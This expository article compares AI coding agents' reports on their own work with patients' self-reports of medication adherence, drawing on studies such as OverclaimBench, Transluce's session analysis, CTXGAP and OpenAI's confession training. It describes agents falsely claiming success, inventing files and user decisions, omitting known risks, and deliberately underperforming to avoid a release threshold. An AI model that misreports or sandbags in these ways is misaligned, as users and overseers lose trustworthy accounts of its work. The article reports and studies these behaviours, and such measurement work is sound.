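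An agent may report false success because it did not notice that anything went wrong. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this explanation less likely by designing 200 tasks that no agent could complete as asked. Most were impossible because a tool was missing or returned an error. They gave the tasks to 11 models and used a model judge to check whether each final answer mentioned the problem.

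| Obstacle | What counted against the agent | Average across 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file does not contain the needed information | Answering without saying so | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similarly named file lies beside it | Answering from the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| The agent has no tool to download the requested file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% |
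| The requested file does not exist online | Not reporting that it is missing | 60.7% |

Some agents went further: they invented a document and saved it under the name the user had asked for. They did this in 22.3% of the tasks without a download tool and 45.0% of those where the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues did not count a run as fabrication if the document or the answer contained any hint that the content was made up.

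GPT-5 reported the problem every time the requested file did not exist, but it did not report it in 62.5% of the tasks with a broken file reader. Guo and colleagues link the good result on missing files to OpenAI's work on reducing deception in that model. If they are right, the training helped with some obstacles much more than with others.

The instructions account for part of these rates. Many of the tasks with a broken reader or an unhelpful file required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report the problem. In a follow-up with three models, removing this requirement lowered the share of unreported problems from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the three models still failed to report the problem in 25%, 30% and 50% of cases.

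### Sessions with real users

These tests show what agents report when work goes wrong, but they can't show how often that happens in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, examined real sessions instead. More than half came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset that Baumann and colleagues collected from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. A model judge checked the sessions for "overselling", meaning any message that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. It counted a claim only if the agent could easily have made an accurate statement instead, such as "I did not run the tests".

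The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the 4,788 public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, or about 86 sessions. A case was severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live. In one severe case, the agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents were meant to rely on. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login.

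A second model argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it, but the milder cases were not checked this way, so the 34.7% probably includes more doubtful ones. The 1.8% may be too low, because the judge could call a case severe only if the transcript alone proved it. The judge also scored each session at its worst moment, so a claim that the agent corrected three messages later still counted. The 34.7% therefore does not mean that a third of sessions ended with a misleading report.

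Transluce also applied the same judge to 3,627 of its own staff's sessions and found overselling in 5.7% and severe overselling in 0.1%. The overselling rate in the public sessions is six times as high. Differences in users, tasks and instructions could all contribute, and the data can't separate their effects. Among the public sessions, the rate ranged from 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.2% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but each figure comes from fewer than 50 sessions. Developers also give different models different work, which could affect the rates.

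In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from *SWE-chat*. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and to classify what had gone wrong. Of 16,118 such episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Typically the agent said that an upload, a test or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

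This method finds only the false reports that a developer noticed and complained about. A clinic would have the same problem if it learned of missed doses only when patients' relatives complained. The method misses cases where the developer fixed the problem without comment or believed the agent. The 22.58% comes to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one. Transluce's judge, which did not need a complaint, flagged nearly twice that share of its public sessions. The samples and definitions differ, but a gap in this direction would also result if many misleading reports went unchallenged.

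Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But episodes overall became rarer relative to the number of messages developers sent, so self-reporting problems could have become rarer too, only more slowly than coding errors. The growing share may also partly reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, which were concentrated in the later months. Self-reporting problems made up 26.66% of episodes in those sessions and 20.36% in code editors. Within each type of session, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

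Users' complaints to one another are an even less direct source. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. Of these, 679 (10.3%) concerned agents that misreported their own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

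Mittal and colleagues did not intend these counts to measure how common the failures are, and their survey of 73 experienced users shows why. They described failures to the participants and asked which ones they had experienced. The kinds experienced most often were not the kinds that appeared most often on Reddit, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, and users can't post about a false report they don't notice.

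### Developers' own figures

AI companies test for this behaviour before they release a model, but few of their figures resemble the ones above. In Anthropic's test of honesty in code summaries, the model summarises a prepared transcript of a coding session that contains failures a user would probably miss, such as tests that did not pass. Claude Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's (2026) review of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

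In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. This doesn't contradict the result of Anthropic's test, because the tasks differ. In Anthropic's test, the failures are in the text the model is summarizing, and it only has to mention them. In OverclaimBench, the model has to keep track of what it hasn't read during a long task. A low rate on the summary test is therefore good evidence that a model will report failures it can see, but weak evidence that it will notice and report what it skipped.

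Other statements in Anthropic's documents concern different kinds of honesty. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", but this refers to cases where the operator instructs the model to assert something false. An agent that overclaims after a file review has received no such instruction.

Smyth and colleagues surveyed developers' documents but quoted no rate from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and did not mention Google. OpenAI trained its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, to try to reduce its false claims about its own actions. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

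A developer's test can also give a misleading result if the model recognises it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a review of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The card does not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, so no one can use these figures to correct the published rates.

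### Why the rates run from 2% to 80%

The table below compares the main figures. The figures for all airline and retail runs, and for misleading reports in all OverclaimBench runs, are the published counts divided by a different total.

| Study | What was counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Severe overselling | All public sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | All public sessions | 34.7% |
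| Mittal and colleagues | Misreported actions | Failures described on Reddit | 10.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reporting | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
| Advani | False success, airline and retail | All runs | 10.3% |
| Advani | False success, airline and retail | Failed runs | 46.7% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit overclaims | All runs | 35.9% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit overclaims | Incomplete runs | 52.8% |
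| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaims and omissions | All runs | 54.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaims and omissions | Incomplete runs | 80.4% |

The severity threshold makes the largest difference. Transluce's two rates, 34.7% and 1.8%, come from the same sessions and the same judge, yet the first is 19 times the second. OverclaimBench has no severity threshold, so it counts a run as an overclaim whether the agent skipped one harmless file or nearly all of them. Its results are therefore more comparable to Transluce's 34.7% than to the 1.8%.

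The choice of task also affects how much overstatement a study finds. Smyth and colleagues looked for reviews that agents tend not to finish, and Guo and colleagues made sure that every run contained a failure for the agent to report. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes frequent overselling but warns that his own use probably makes it more common and more visible, because he often gives agents very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

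Even with the severity threshold and the tasks held fixed, the overclaiming rate depends on the denominator. OverclaimBench's 409 explicit overclaims are 35.9% of all runs and 52.8% of incomplete ones. The first figure measures how often a user who sets such tasks will receive a false claim, and the second measures how often agents overclaim when they have not finished the work. The two can rank models differently. Claude Fable 5 overclaimed in 39% of all its runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 48%, but in incomplete runs the rate was 73.6% for Fable 5 and 64.0% for Sonnet 5. Fable 5's overall rate was lower because it finished more of its reviews.

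A model can therefore produce fewer false reports by finishing more of its work, just as the gap in an HIV trial shrank when more participants took their pills. A falling rate of false reports across all runs helps users, but it doesn't show that the model has become more likely to report a failure when one occurs.

A user who has just read "I reviewed every file" needs to know how likely the claim is to be true. The measure of this is the positive predictive value, the share of such claims that match the record, and neither denominator gives it. OverclaimBench allows only an upper limit, because Smyth and colleagues did not count how often agents claimed a complete review in the 366 runs where they had done one. If they always did, 366 of 775 claims were true, or 47%. The claim therefore raised the chance of a complete review from 32%, the share among all runs, to at most 47%. In VOICE,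 a woman's claim to have taken a tablet in the past week raised the chance that she had from 32%, the share among all the women, to 33%.

Completion claims are more trustworthy where agents usually succeed. In Advani's airline and retail runs, agents succeeded at 78% of tasks and falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures. Even so, up to 88% of all their success claims were true, assuming every successful run ended with such a claim.

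## How the way of asking shapes the report

A report depends partly on how it was requested, whether it is a patient's answer to a set question or an agent's free-form closing message. Adherence researchers have compared ways of asking for decades, and researchers who study agents have recently begun to do the same.

### Recall periods and rating scales

Adherence questions cover very different periods. Simoni, Kurth and colleagues (2006), in *Self-Report Measures of Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence*, reviewed 77 studies of HIV treatment and found recall periods from 2 to 365 days, with seven days the most common. *Optimal recall period and response task for self-reported HIV medication adherence* (2008) compares the answers of 156 participants with records from electronic caps at 643 visits. Participants overstated their adherence by 17 percentage points when asked about three days, 14 points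 for seven days and 9 points for a month, although one would expect people to remember a shorter period better.

The form of the answer also mattered. When asked about the month, participants overstated their adherence by 12 points when they gave a frequency, 12 points when they gave a percentage, and 3 points when they rated it. The 9-point figure for the month is the average of these three results, so part of the longer period's advantage may come from the rating question. The researchers also had to convert each rating into a percentage to compare it with the cap data, and the 3-point figure depends on how they did so.

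Asking about a much longer period can make the answers less accurate. *Comparing the validity of self-reported adherence measures for multiple micronutrient supplementation* (Tamene, Lakew and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,243 pregnant women in Ethiopia who had received a daily supplement one to four months earlier. Interviewers questioned the women at home and then counted the tablets left in their bottles. By the tablet count, 49.3% of the women had taken at least 65% of their tablets, but by their own accounts 66.4% had done so over the past 30 days and 81.9% since they started. The women reported how many days they had missed, and the researchers subtracted this number from the length of the period. Any missed day a woman forgot was therefore counted as a tablet taken, and women had more missed days to forget over the longer period.

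Tamene and colleagues preferred the 30-day question because it classified individual women most accurately, but it identified only 46.4% of those whose counts fell below the threshold. Their figures imply that about 70% of women who gave a low answer had a low count, compared with 51% of all the women, and that about 59% of those who gave a high answer had an adequate count, compared with 49% overall. A question about the previous day came closest to the count for the group as a whole (54.3%), but it classified individuals less accurately, so some of its errors must have cancelled out.

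Results also depend on what the researchers count as a lapse. *Accuracy and concordance of measurement methods to assess non-adherence after renal transplantation* followed kidney-transplant patients, who have to take their drugs at regular times. Over the whole study, 70.3% reported full adherence when a dose could be up to two hours early or late, and 23.2% when the limit was 30 minutes. Strict scoring can even reverse the usual gap. In one study that Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao reviewed, adherence was 70–71% by electronic monitoring and 38–39% by questionnaire. They suggest that strict cutoffs help explain why questionnaires gave a lower average than electronic monitors across the review (54% against 70%).

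### Interviewers, computers and assurances

Stirratt, Dunbar-Jacob and colleagues (2015), in *Self-report measures of medication adherence behavior*, made ten recommendations for a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health. They favour a tested questionnaire that asks for an overall estimate of adherence over 30 days, because people mostly estimate instead of counting doses. They advise researchers to use a computer instead of an interviewer, to have different staff ask about adherence and counsel patients, and to begin by saying that many people miss doses. Because most errors overstate adherence, they suggest treating any answer short of perfect adherence as a sign of non-adherence. A later review of supplement use in poorer countries, *A systematic review of methodological approaches and measurement of adherence*, repeats several of these recommendations.

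Much of this advice is meant to counter people's tendency to present themselves favourably. Stirratt and colleagues cite a Dutch study that scored HIV patients on this tendency. Reported adherence was related to the amount of virus in the blood among patients with low scores, but the study found no significant relationship among those with high scores.

The evidence that people report more honestly to computers is mixed. On sensitive subjects in general, people disclose more to a computer than to an interviewer. But when researchers randomly assigned children with asthma and their caregivers to a computer, an interviewer or a paper form, the three groups overstated inhaler use to about the same extent. In VOICE, 6% of the tablet group told the computer that they had taken no tablets, only slightly more than the 4% who told an interviewer. The women also used the computer to rate how well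 they had followed the instructions over the past four weeks. This question combined three of the recommended features, yet van der Straten and colleagues found that most women rated themselves highly whether or not their samples showed recent use.

The FEM-PrEP trial combined several of these techniques. Agot and colleagues report that the interviewers were not the women's counsellors. The interviewers began by explaining that some participants take the pills and some do not, and they had learned to assure women that no answer would upset them and to express no opinion on the answers. They asked about pill-taking as a number of days over the past week and as a general estimate over the past four weeks. Even so, drug levels supported fewer than half of the women's reports of taking their pills.

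This result shows that the techniques were not enough. It can't show whether they had any effect, because every woman in FEM-PrEP answered under the same conditions. Stirratt and colleagues recommend the opening assurance but give no figure for its effect.

The women's situation may have affected their answers more than the wording of the questions did. In interviews during the trial, 3 of 63 women (5%) admitted that they had misreported missed pills. In exit interviews, held after the announcement that the trial would close early, 10 of 54 (19%) did. By then, no one could lose her place in the trial by admitting it. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different women. Earlier, 43 of 48 women had told interviewers that they would be comfortable reporting missed pills, but that answer was also a self-report to study staff and had the same weakness as the others.

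### Direct questions in the clinic

Doctors in ordinary care ask less systematically than trial interviewers. Steele, Jackson and Gutmann (1990), in *Have You Been Taking Your Pills?*, analysed recordings of 75 clinic visits by patients with high blood pressure. Just before the visit, 38 of these patients had told a research assistant that they had missed at least eight doses in the past month. The clinicians did not know this. The recordings therefore show which ways of asking led patients to tell the clinician what they had just told the assistant. The counts below cover 37 of the 38 visits.

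| How the subject came up | Visits | Visits in which the clinician learned of or suspected the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The patient raised it unprompted | 5 | 5 |
| Indirect question, such as whether the patient had noticed any changes | 9 | 0 |
| Simple direct question, such as "You've been taking your medications?" | 13 | 8 |
| Detailed questions about medicines, doses and times | 10 | 8 |

An indirect question assumes the patient is taking the medicine, so it gives the patient no opening to admit otherwise. A direct question can also discourage an admission. In another recorded visit, a clinician praised a patient's blood pressure as "really good" and only then asked about her tablets. Detailed questions sometimes revealed errors that patients had not noticed. One patient, for example, was taking a drug twice a day instead of three times. The numbers are small, and because the clinicians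 chose how to ask, other differences between the visits may explain part of the result.

*Helping patients follow prescribed treatment* (2002) concludes that doctors will detect most adherence problems if they ask directly and watch for missed appointments and treatment that isn't working. But in VOICE, asking directly identified only about 5% of the women who were not taking their tablets. A direct question works well with patients who would mention a lapse if the subject came up, but much less well with people who have a reason to conceal one.

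### What agents can answer on request

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information an agent leaves out of its routine reports but can give when asked. Their test, CTXGAP, uses 37 programming tasks, each based on a reported issue in open-source Python software. For each task, the agent investigated the issue, wrote a fix, ran tests and assessed the remaining risk, reporting to the user after each of these four stages.

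At each stage, a language model read the full record of the session and picked out facts about the state of the work, such as failed attempts, decisions and risks. It then wrote questions about these facts, with reference answers. This produced 4,799 usable questions. A copy of the model that had not seen the session answered them from different parts of the record. The researchers also asked the agent itself, in a copy of its session where it made no further tool calls. A model judge gave each answer full, half or no credit.

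| Who answered, and from what | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent itself, on request | 93.6% |
| A reader with the full record | 92.7% |
| A reader with the full record except the agent's reasoning | 89.0% |
| A reader with everything the terminal window displayed | 73.6% |
| A reader with the agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |

The gap of 40.7 points between the full record and the reports measures missing information, not false statements. Little of that information was available only in the agent's private reasoning, since a reader who didn't see the reasoning still scored 89.0%. The gap also remained when the work succeeded. At the last stage of the 30 tasks where the final code passed tests the agent had never seen, a reader scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, even though the user had just asked about remaining risks.

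One of the missing risks arose in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had worked out that on sites with certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then used another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. Its reports did not convey this. A reader with the full record answered the question about this risk correctly in all three attempts, and a reader with the reports failed all three.

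The 93.6% doesn't show that a user could have learned as much by asking, because the model that wrote the questions had read the log. Some of its questions revealed what the user most needed to know. In the Django case, it asked why the risk of a server error was more extensive than the agent had first believed, which a user could ask only if they already knew there was a risk. A doctor can ask every patient about missed doses, but an agent's user often can't tell which failures to ask about.

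The size of the gap depends on the choice of questions. One model wrote, answered and mostly graded them, and the questions may overrepresent small details such as file names. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the whole measurement on the same sessions with a DeepSeek model, the gap was 39.8 points. It was 36.1 points among 125 sampled questions that both models rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions, although no human supervisor judged their relevance. The 37 tasks were easier than average for the set they came from, and the gap on the other 39 tasks in that set was 46.2 points.

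### Mentioned but insufficient

Two annotators examined 195 of the facts that readers could not recover from the reports. By weighted estimate, the reports did not mention 42.1% of such facts according to one annotator and 33.7% according to the other. They judged a larger share, 55.4% and 59.2% respectively, to be "mentioned but insufficient", meaning that the report referred to the matter without the detail needed to answer the question. In one case, a report mentioned that the agent had checked its work with a fake version of psql, a database program. The agent had written two test scripts for this, but the report did not name them or explain what each one did.

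For each of 99 facts of this kind, Xu and colleagues added a sentence to the report that only mentioned the fact. The readers' score changed by −0.2 points, well within the margin of error. The reports already mentioned these matters, so a second mention gave readers nothing more to answer from. Adding evidence from the session instead raised the score by 18.9 points over the bare mention. That figure is probably too high, because the reference answers guided the choice of evidence.

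A researcher who only counts the topics a report mentions will therefore overestimate how much a reader learns from it. "I tested the fix" mentions testing, but a reader also needs to know what the tests covered and whether any failed.

More specific requests produced fuller reports, mostly by making them longer. When Xu and colleagues added an ordinary summary to the existing reports, readers' scores barely rose, from 51.2% to 51.8%. Asking for the kinds of information that reports usually lack raised the score to 68.6%, on a slightly smaller set of cases, but the typical summary grew from about 1,600 to 5,700 characters. When Guo and colleagues gave agents impossible tasks, telling the agents to report anything unusual helped only partly.

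Length explains only part of the difference. In another experiment, a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about their original length. Readers scored about eight points higher with the rewritten reports, whether or not the request named particular kinds of information. The original reports could therefore have given the user more information in the same space.

### Short reports and abandoned plans

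In ordinary use, agents' reports leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare the report with the log in 5,115 of their 5,851 sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. They also asked a language model to list the types of action each report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. The lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

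Leaving out most actions is not dishonest in itself. A typical report makes too few claims to cover more than about 7% of the actions, and few users would want a list of every file the agent opened. When the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. The difference would probably be larger if agents omitted actions mainly to hide poor work.

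An omission misleads when the reader would reasonably take silence to mean that nothing was wrong. In another CTXGAP session, the agent temporarily removed its own changes, a command failed, and the agent then restored the changes and completed the check. Leaving this failure out of the report probably did the user little harm, but leaving out the Django error could have affected a decision to release the fix.

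Because Smyth and colleagues asked agents to describe the scope of the review, an agent that did not mention its unread files had failed to answer a question. Similarly, a patient who talks only about side effects when asked about missed doses has not answered the question.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports lean towards the agent's original plan when the work departs from it. For each of 2,327 sessions, they reduced the stated plan, the log and the report to sequences drawn from six types of action, then measured whether the report's sequence fitted better within the plan's or the log's. When the agent had followed its plan exactly, the report usually fitted the log better. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the better the report fitted the plan relative to the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Across all sessions the median report fitted both equally well,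 so agents' reports do not generally lean towards the plan.

This finding is less certain than the one about omission. The comparison is coarse because each report contains about four claims. Both measures also depend on the log, so a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report poorly. That would produce some correlation even if the agent had not relied on its plan. Controlling for the length of the three sequences barely changed the result, but this does not account for the variety of actions in the log.

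Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about intent. They suggest that training may favour coherent accounts, or that agents may base their summaries on the plan, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Separate honesty reports

Another approach is to leave the ordinary report unchanged and ask for a second one whose only purpose is honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) presented this method as an early proof of concept. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) explained the reasoning behind it and added new results.

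After answering, the model is prompted to write a "confession" that lists the objectives a good answer should have met, states whether the model met each one and why, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. During training, a judge model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for its answer and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

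In FEM-PrEP, interviewers could only say that they would not be upset by an admission, and each woman had to decide whether to trust them. Confession training does not rely on trust, because the reward for the confession is separate from the reward for the task. The list of objectives also works like the detailed questions in Steele and colleagues' recordings, because the model has to account for each requirement in turn.

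Barak and colleagues expect models to confess honestly because honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This should be likely when the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

They tested the idea by having the model write sentences of set lengths for a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence regardless of its real length, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge scored them.

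That figure covers one kind of failure, which is easy to check once the model has reported it. Barak and colleagues also ran a range of tests unlike the training tasks. Even before training, the model's confessions were mostly accurate when it had not misbehaved. Training made it more likely to admit when misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. Their follow-up breaks these results down by type of confession but gives no overall error rate.

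On one test, however, full confessions became rarer after training. The test checked whether the model would fail on purpose after being told that a score above 50% would prevent its release. Most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

Confessions are less reliable when the model was confused than when it broke a rule intentionally. This limits their use for detecting false success, because an agent that has misread its test results is likely to repeat the mistake in its confession. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out problems that no one thought to ask about. In the Django session, a check of each requirement would have revealed the server error only if a requirement covered it or the model listed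 it among its uncertainties.

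## What clinical monitors record and what they miss

Researchers need a record to check patients' answers against, however carefully they word the questions. Each type of clinical record covers only part of the process by which a dose reaches the body. A doctor prescribes the medicine, a pharmacy dispenses it, the patient opens the container and swallows a tablet, and the gut absorbs the drug into the blood. Refill data record dispensing, and electronic caps record when the container is opened. Pill counts measure how many tablets have left the container by the next visit, and assays detect the drug after it has been absorbed.

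To conclude that a patient took a dose, researchers have to infer the steps that the instrument did not observe. If the patient refilled a prescription, they infer that the patient opened the bottle on schedule. If the bottle was opened, they infer that the patient removed one dose, and if a tablet is missing, they infer that the patient swallowed it. When an assay detects the drug in the blood, they have to work backwards to how many doses the patient took and when.

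Some doses never reach the patient. Lam and Fresco call it primary non-adherence when a patient never collects a newly prescribed medicine. A calculation that begins with the first collected supply leaves these patients out. Other patients run out of pills. In *Measuring adherence to antiretroviral therapy in northern Tanzania*, Lyimo, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2011) gave electronic caps to 23 people taking HIV drugs at a rural clinic. The patients often missed doses in the days before a clinic visit because the clinic had given them too few pills to last until then.

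### Refill records

Refill data are cheap because pharmacies and insurers already keep them. A common summary is the proportion of days covered (PDC):

PDC = (days in the period on which the patient had the medicine available ÷ all days in the period) × 100%

Suppose a patient is prescribed one tablet a day and collects 30 tablets on each of days 1, 26 and 66 of a 90-day period. The first supply covers days 1 to 30. The patient collects the second five days early, so it covers days 31 to 60. Nothing covers days 61 to 65. The last supply covers days 66 to 90, with five tablets left over. The patient therefore has medicine on 85 of the 90 days, and the PDC is 94%.

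The answer depends on how the researchers treat the early refill. *Statin adherence improves with age and subsequent treatment sequences* counts the refill from the day after the old supply runs out, as in this example. Counting it from the day of collection would give only 80 covered days, or 89%. Dividing the 90 tablets by the 90 days would give 100% and hide the gap. *Patient-Level Exposure to Actionable Pharmacogenomic Medications* treats an overlap of up to seven days as an early refill but does not count a longer overlap, on the assumption that the pharmacy was replacing lost medicine. CMS, the US agency for Medicare, also adjusts for days spent in hospital when it rates insurance plans, according to its *2023 star ratings technical notes*.

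Health insurers often use a threshold percentage to decide whether a patient counts as adherent. New Hampshire Medicaid's *Appendix V Proportion of Days Covered (PDC) Calculations* sets the threshold at 80% for diabetes and cardiovascular drugs and 90% for HIV drugs, the levels above which patients are reasonably likely to get most of the benefit. The patient in the example meets both thresholds.

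PDC is usually an upper bound on use, because patients can't take tablets they don't have and may not take all the ones they do have. If the patient in the example had taken every second tablet but collected each supply on the same dates, the PDC would still be 94%, and actual use would be about half that. In one study that Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao reviewed, PDC was 97.8%, while electronic monitoring of the same patients gave 42.7%. In another, a similar refill measure gave 89–93% and electronic caps gave 55–61%.

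The bound fails if the patient has another source of medicine, such as tablets left from before the period or a purchase outside the insurance plan. *All that glisters is not gold* (Wetzels, Nelemans and colleagues, 2006) reports an average refill rate of 108.9% for 146 Dutch patients with high blood pressure, which indicates that many were building up a stock. Patients with a stock can keep taking tablets through a gap in their refills.

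Wetzels and colleagues also found that 27 patients had adherence below 85% for at least one of their drugs according to refill data, but only five did according to electronic caps. These results are consistent with refills setting an upper bound on use in the same period, because the two measures covered different periods. The refill data came from the year before the study, and the cap data came from two months during it, when the patients knew about the monitor.

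The prescription records in *Group-Based Trajectory Model to Assess Adjuvant Endocrine Therapy Adherence Pattern*, which came from outpatient pharmacies in Texas's Rio Grande Valley, did not even show whether patients had picked up the medicine.

### Pill counts

In the HIV-prevention trial FEM-PrEP, each woman received a bottle of 30 pills about every 28 days, and staff could also give back as many as seven pills she had returned earlier. At the next visit, staff compared the number of missing pills with the number of days since her previous visit. A woman who took home 35 pills and came back 28 days later with seven had, by this calculation, taken one a day.

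The number of missing pills equals the number swallowed only if the woman lost none, gave none away, left none at home and threw none out. The count also doesn't show when she took them, so 28 missing pills could mean one a day for four weeks or two a day for two weeks. Agot and colleagues reported that pill counts were consistent with at most one missed day in 82% of the intervals between visits, but blood levels supported only about a quarter of those counts.

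Pill counts can also underestimate adherence. Lam and Fresco point out that patients with long-term conditions often collect a new supply before the old one runs out. If the calculation starts on the day the pharmacy dispensed the new bottle, the days the patient spent finishing the old one look like missed doses.

### Electronic caps

Researchers usually calculate adherence from a cap's recorded opening times by counting each opening as one dose. *Taking adherence* is the number of openings divided by the number of doses due. *Timing adherence* is the share of doses taken at roughly the right interval. Lyimo and colleagues accepted intervals of 9 to 15 hours for drugs due every 12 hours. A stricter daily measure is the share of days with exactly the prescribed number of openings.

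These measures can differ for the same week. A patient on two doses a day might open the bottle twice on each weekday, once on Saturday and three times on Sunday. That makes 14 openings for 14 doses, so taking adherence is 100%, but only five of the seven days (71%) had the correct number of openings.

All of these measures assume that each opening was a dose. Denhaerynck, Schäfer-Keller and colleagues (2008), in *Examining assumptions regarding valid electronic monitoring of medication therapy*, tested this assumption with 250 kidney-transplant patients in Switzerland. The patients used the caps for three months and wrote down every mismatch between opening the bottle and taking the drug. The hardware was reliable; 61 patients dropped their caps without visible effect on the data. But one cap gradually stopped recording, and the researchers found the fault because the patient using it insisted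 that his adherence was better than the data suggested.

The patients' handling of the bottles caused more problems. Of the 249 patients with working caps, 155 (62%) noted at least one mismatch. Most mismatches were isolated, since the researchers made 1,084 corrections to a database of 44,761 events, or about 2.4%. In 28% of the corrections, the patient had taken pills out early and swallowed them later. Patients most often attributed the mismatches to outings, trips or meetings. Others had used a different supply, opened the wrong bottle or shown the device to visitors.

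Longer lapses had a greater effect. Twenty-three patients had periods when they didn't use the bottle as instructed, and the researchers removed an average of 13.6 days from each of their records. This raised the average share of correctly dosed days from 92.9% to 96.3%, which means that nearly half of the apparent dosing errors were errors in using the monitor.

These corrections rely on what patients say, although the record is valuable because it doesn't depend on that. Denhaerynck and colleagues accept this, arguing that if a patient says the bottle stayed at home during a holiday, ignoring the explanation would be less accurate than using it. But they also cite evidence that patients who miss doses tend to keep poor notes, so the corrections may work least well for the patients researchers most need to identify.

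The Tanzanian study shows what is at stake in a long gap. Six of the 23 patients had periods of between 12 and 71 days with no openings at all. Lyimo and colleagues looked for an explanation of each one:

- Two patients had already told an interviewer that they left the bottle at home when they travelled, because they feared someone would steal it.
- Two had said they always used the bottle, but the clinic's records showed that they had come late to collect their pills during the gap. The researchers concluded that these patients really had missed doses.
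- One had collected pills on time and, when the researchers asked again, described a six-week trip without the bottle. The gap in the data was also six weeks.
- The researchers could not reach the last patient.

The cap data looked the same whether a patient took every pill from another container or took none. The researchers needed refill dates to identify the missed doses and patients' accounts to identify the trips. They excluded the three travellers' gaps from the adherence calculation but included the gap of the patient they could not reach, although they had no evidence that this patient had stopped taking the drugs.

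Caps can also undercount doses across a whole group. *Utility of Different Adherence Measures for PrEP* compares people assigned to daily HIV-prevention pills at sites in Uganda and Kenya. The Ugandans opened their bottles a median of seven times a week and the Kenyans five times. Yet the median drug level in hair was the same at both sites, and the level in plasma was slightly higher in Kenya. Most likely, some Kenyan participants took out several pills at once. With only 21 participants in Kenya, differences in how people absorb the drug could also have contributed.

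For most purposes, these errors may be small enough to ignore. *Improving medication adherence in diabetes type 2 patients* cites studies that predicted blood drug levels from the recorded opening times and found that the predictions matched the measured levels well. Denhaerynck and colleagues caution that the company that makes the caps supported one such study, and that no one knows how closely its patients followed the instructions.

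### Sensors closer to the dose

A patient can use an inhaler on time and still get little of the drug, so inhalers make it easier to see what a record of pill bottle openings misses. Many inhalers have a counter that shows how many doses remain. In *Does device matter for inhaled therapies in advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, Mannan, Foo and Cochrane (2019) warn that a counter can register extra doses when someone drops or knocks the inhaler, and that a patient can release a puff into the air.

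D'Arcy, MacHale and colleagues (2014), in *A Method to Assess Adherence in Inhaler Use*, attached a small microphone to the inhalers of people with asthma. The device recorded from when the patient opened the inhaler until they closed it, and stored the time. Each step has its own sound. The lever that releases the powder makes a click lasting 20 to 30 milliseconds, and breathing in sounds different from breathing out. In laboratory tests, the loudness of an inhalation correlated closely with the speed of the air, so the researchers could identify breaths too weak to draw in the drug properly. They also found that breathing out into a primed inhaler could blow away more than half the dose.

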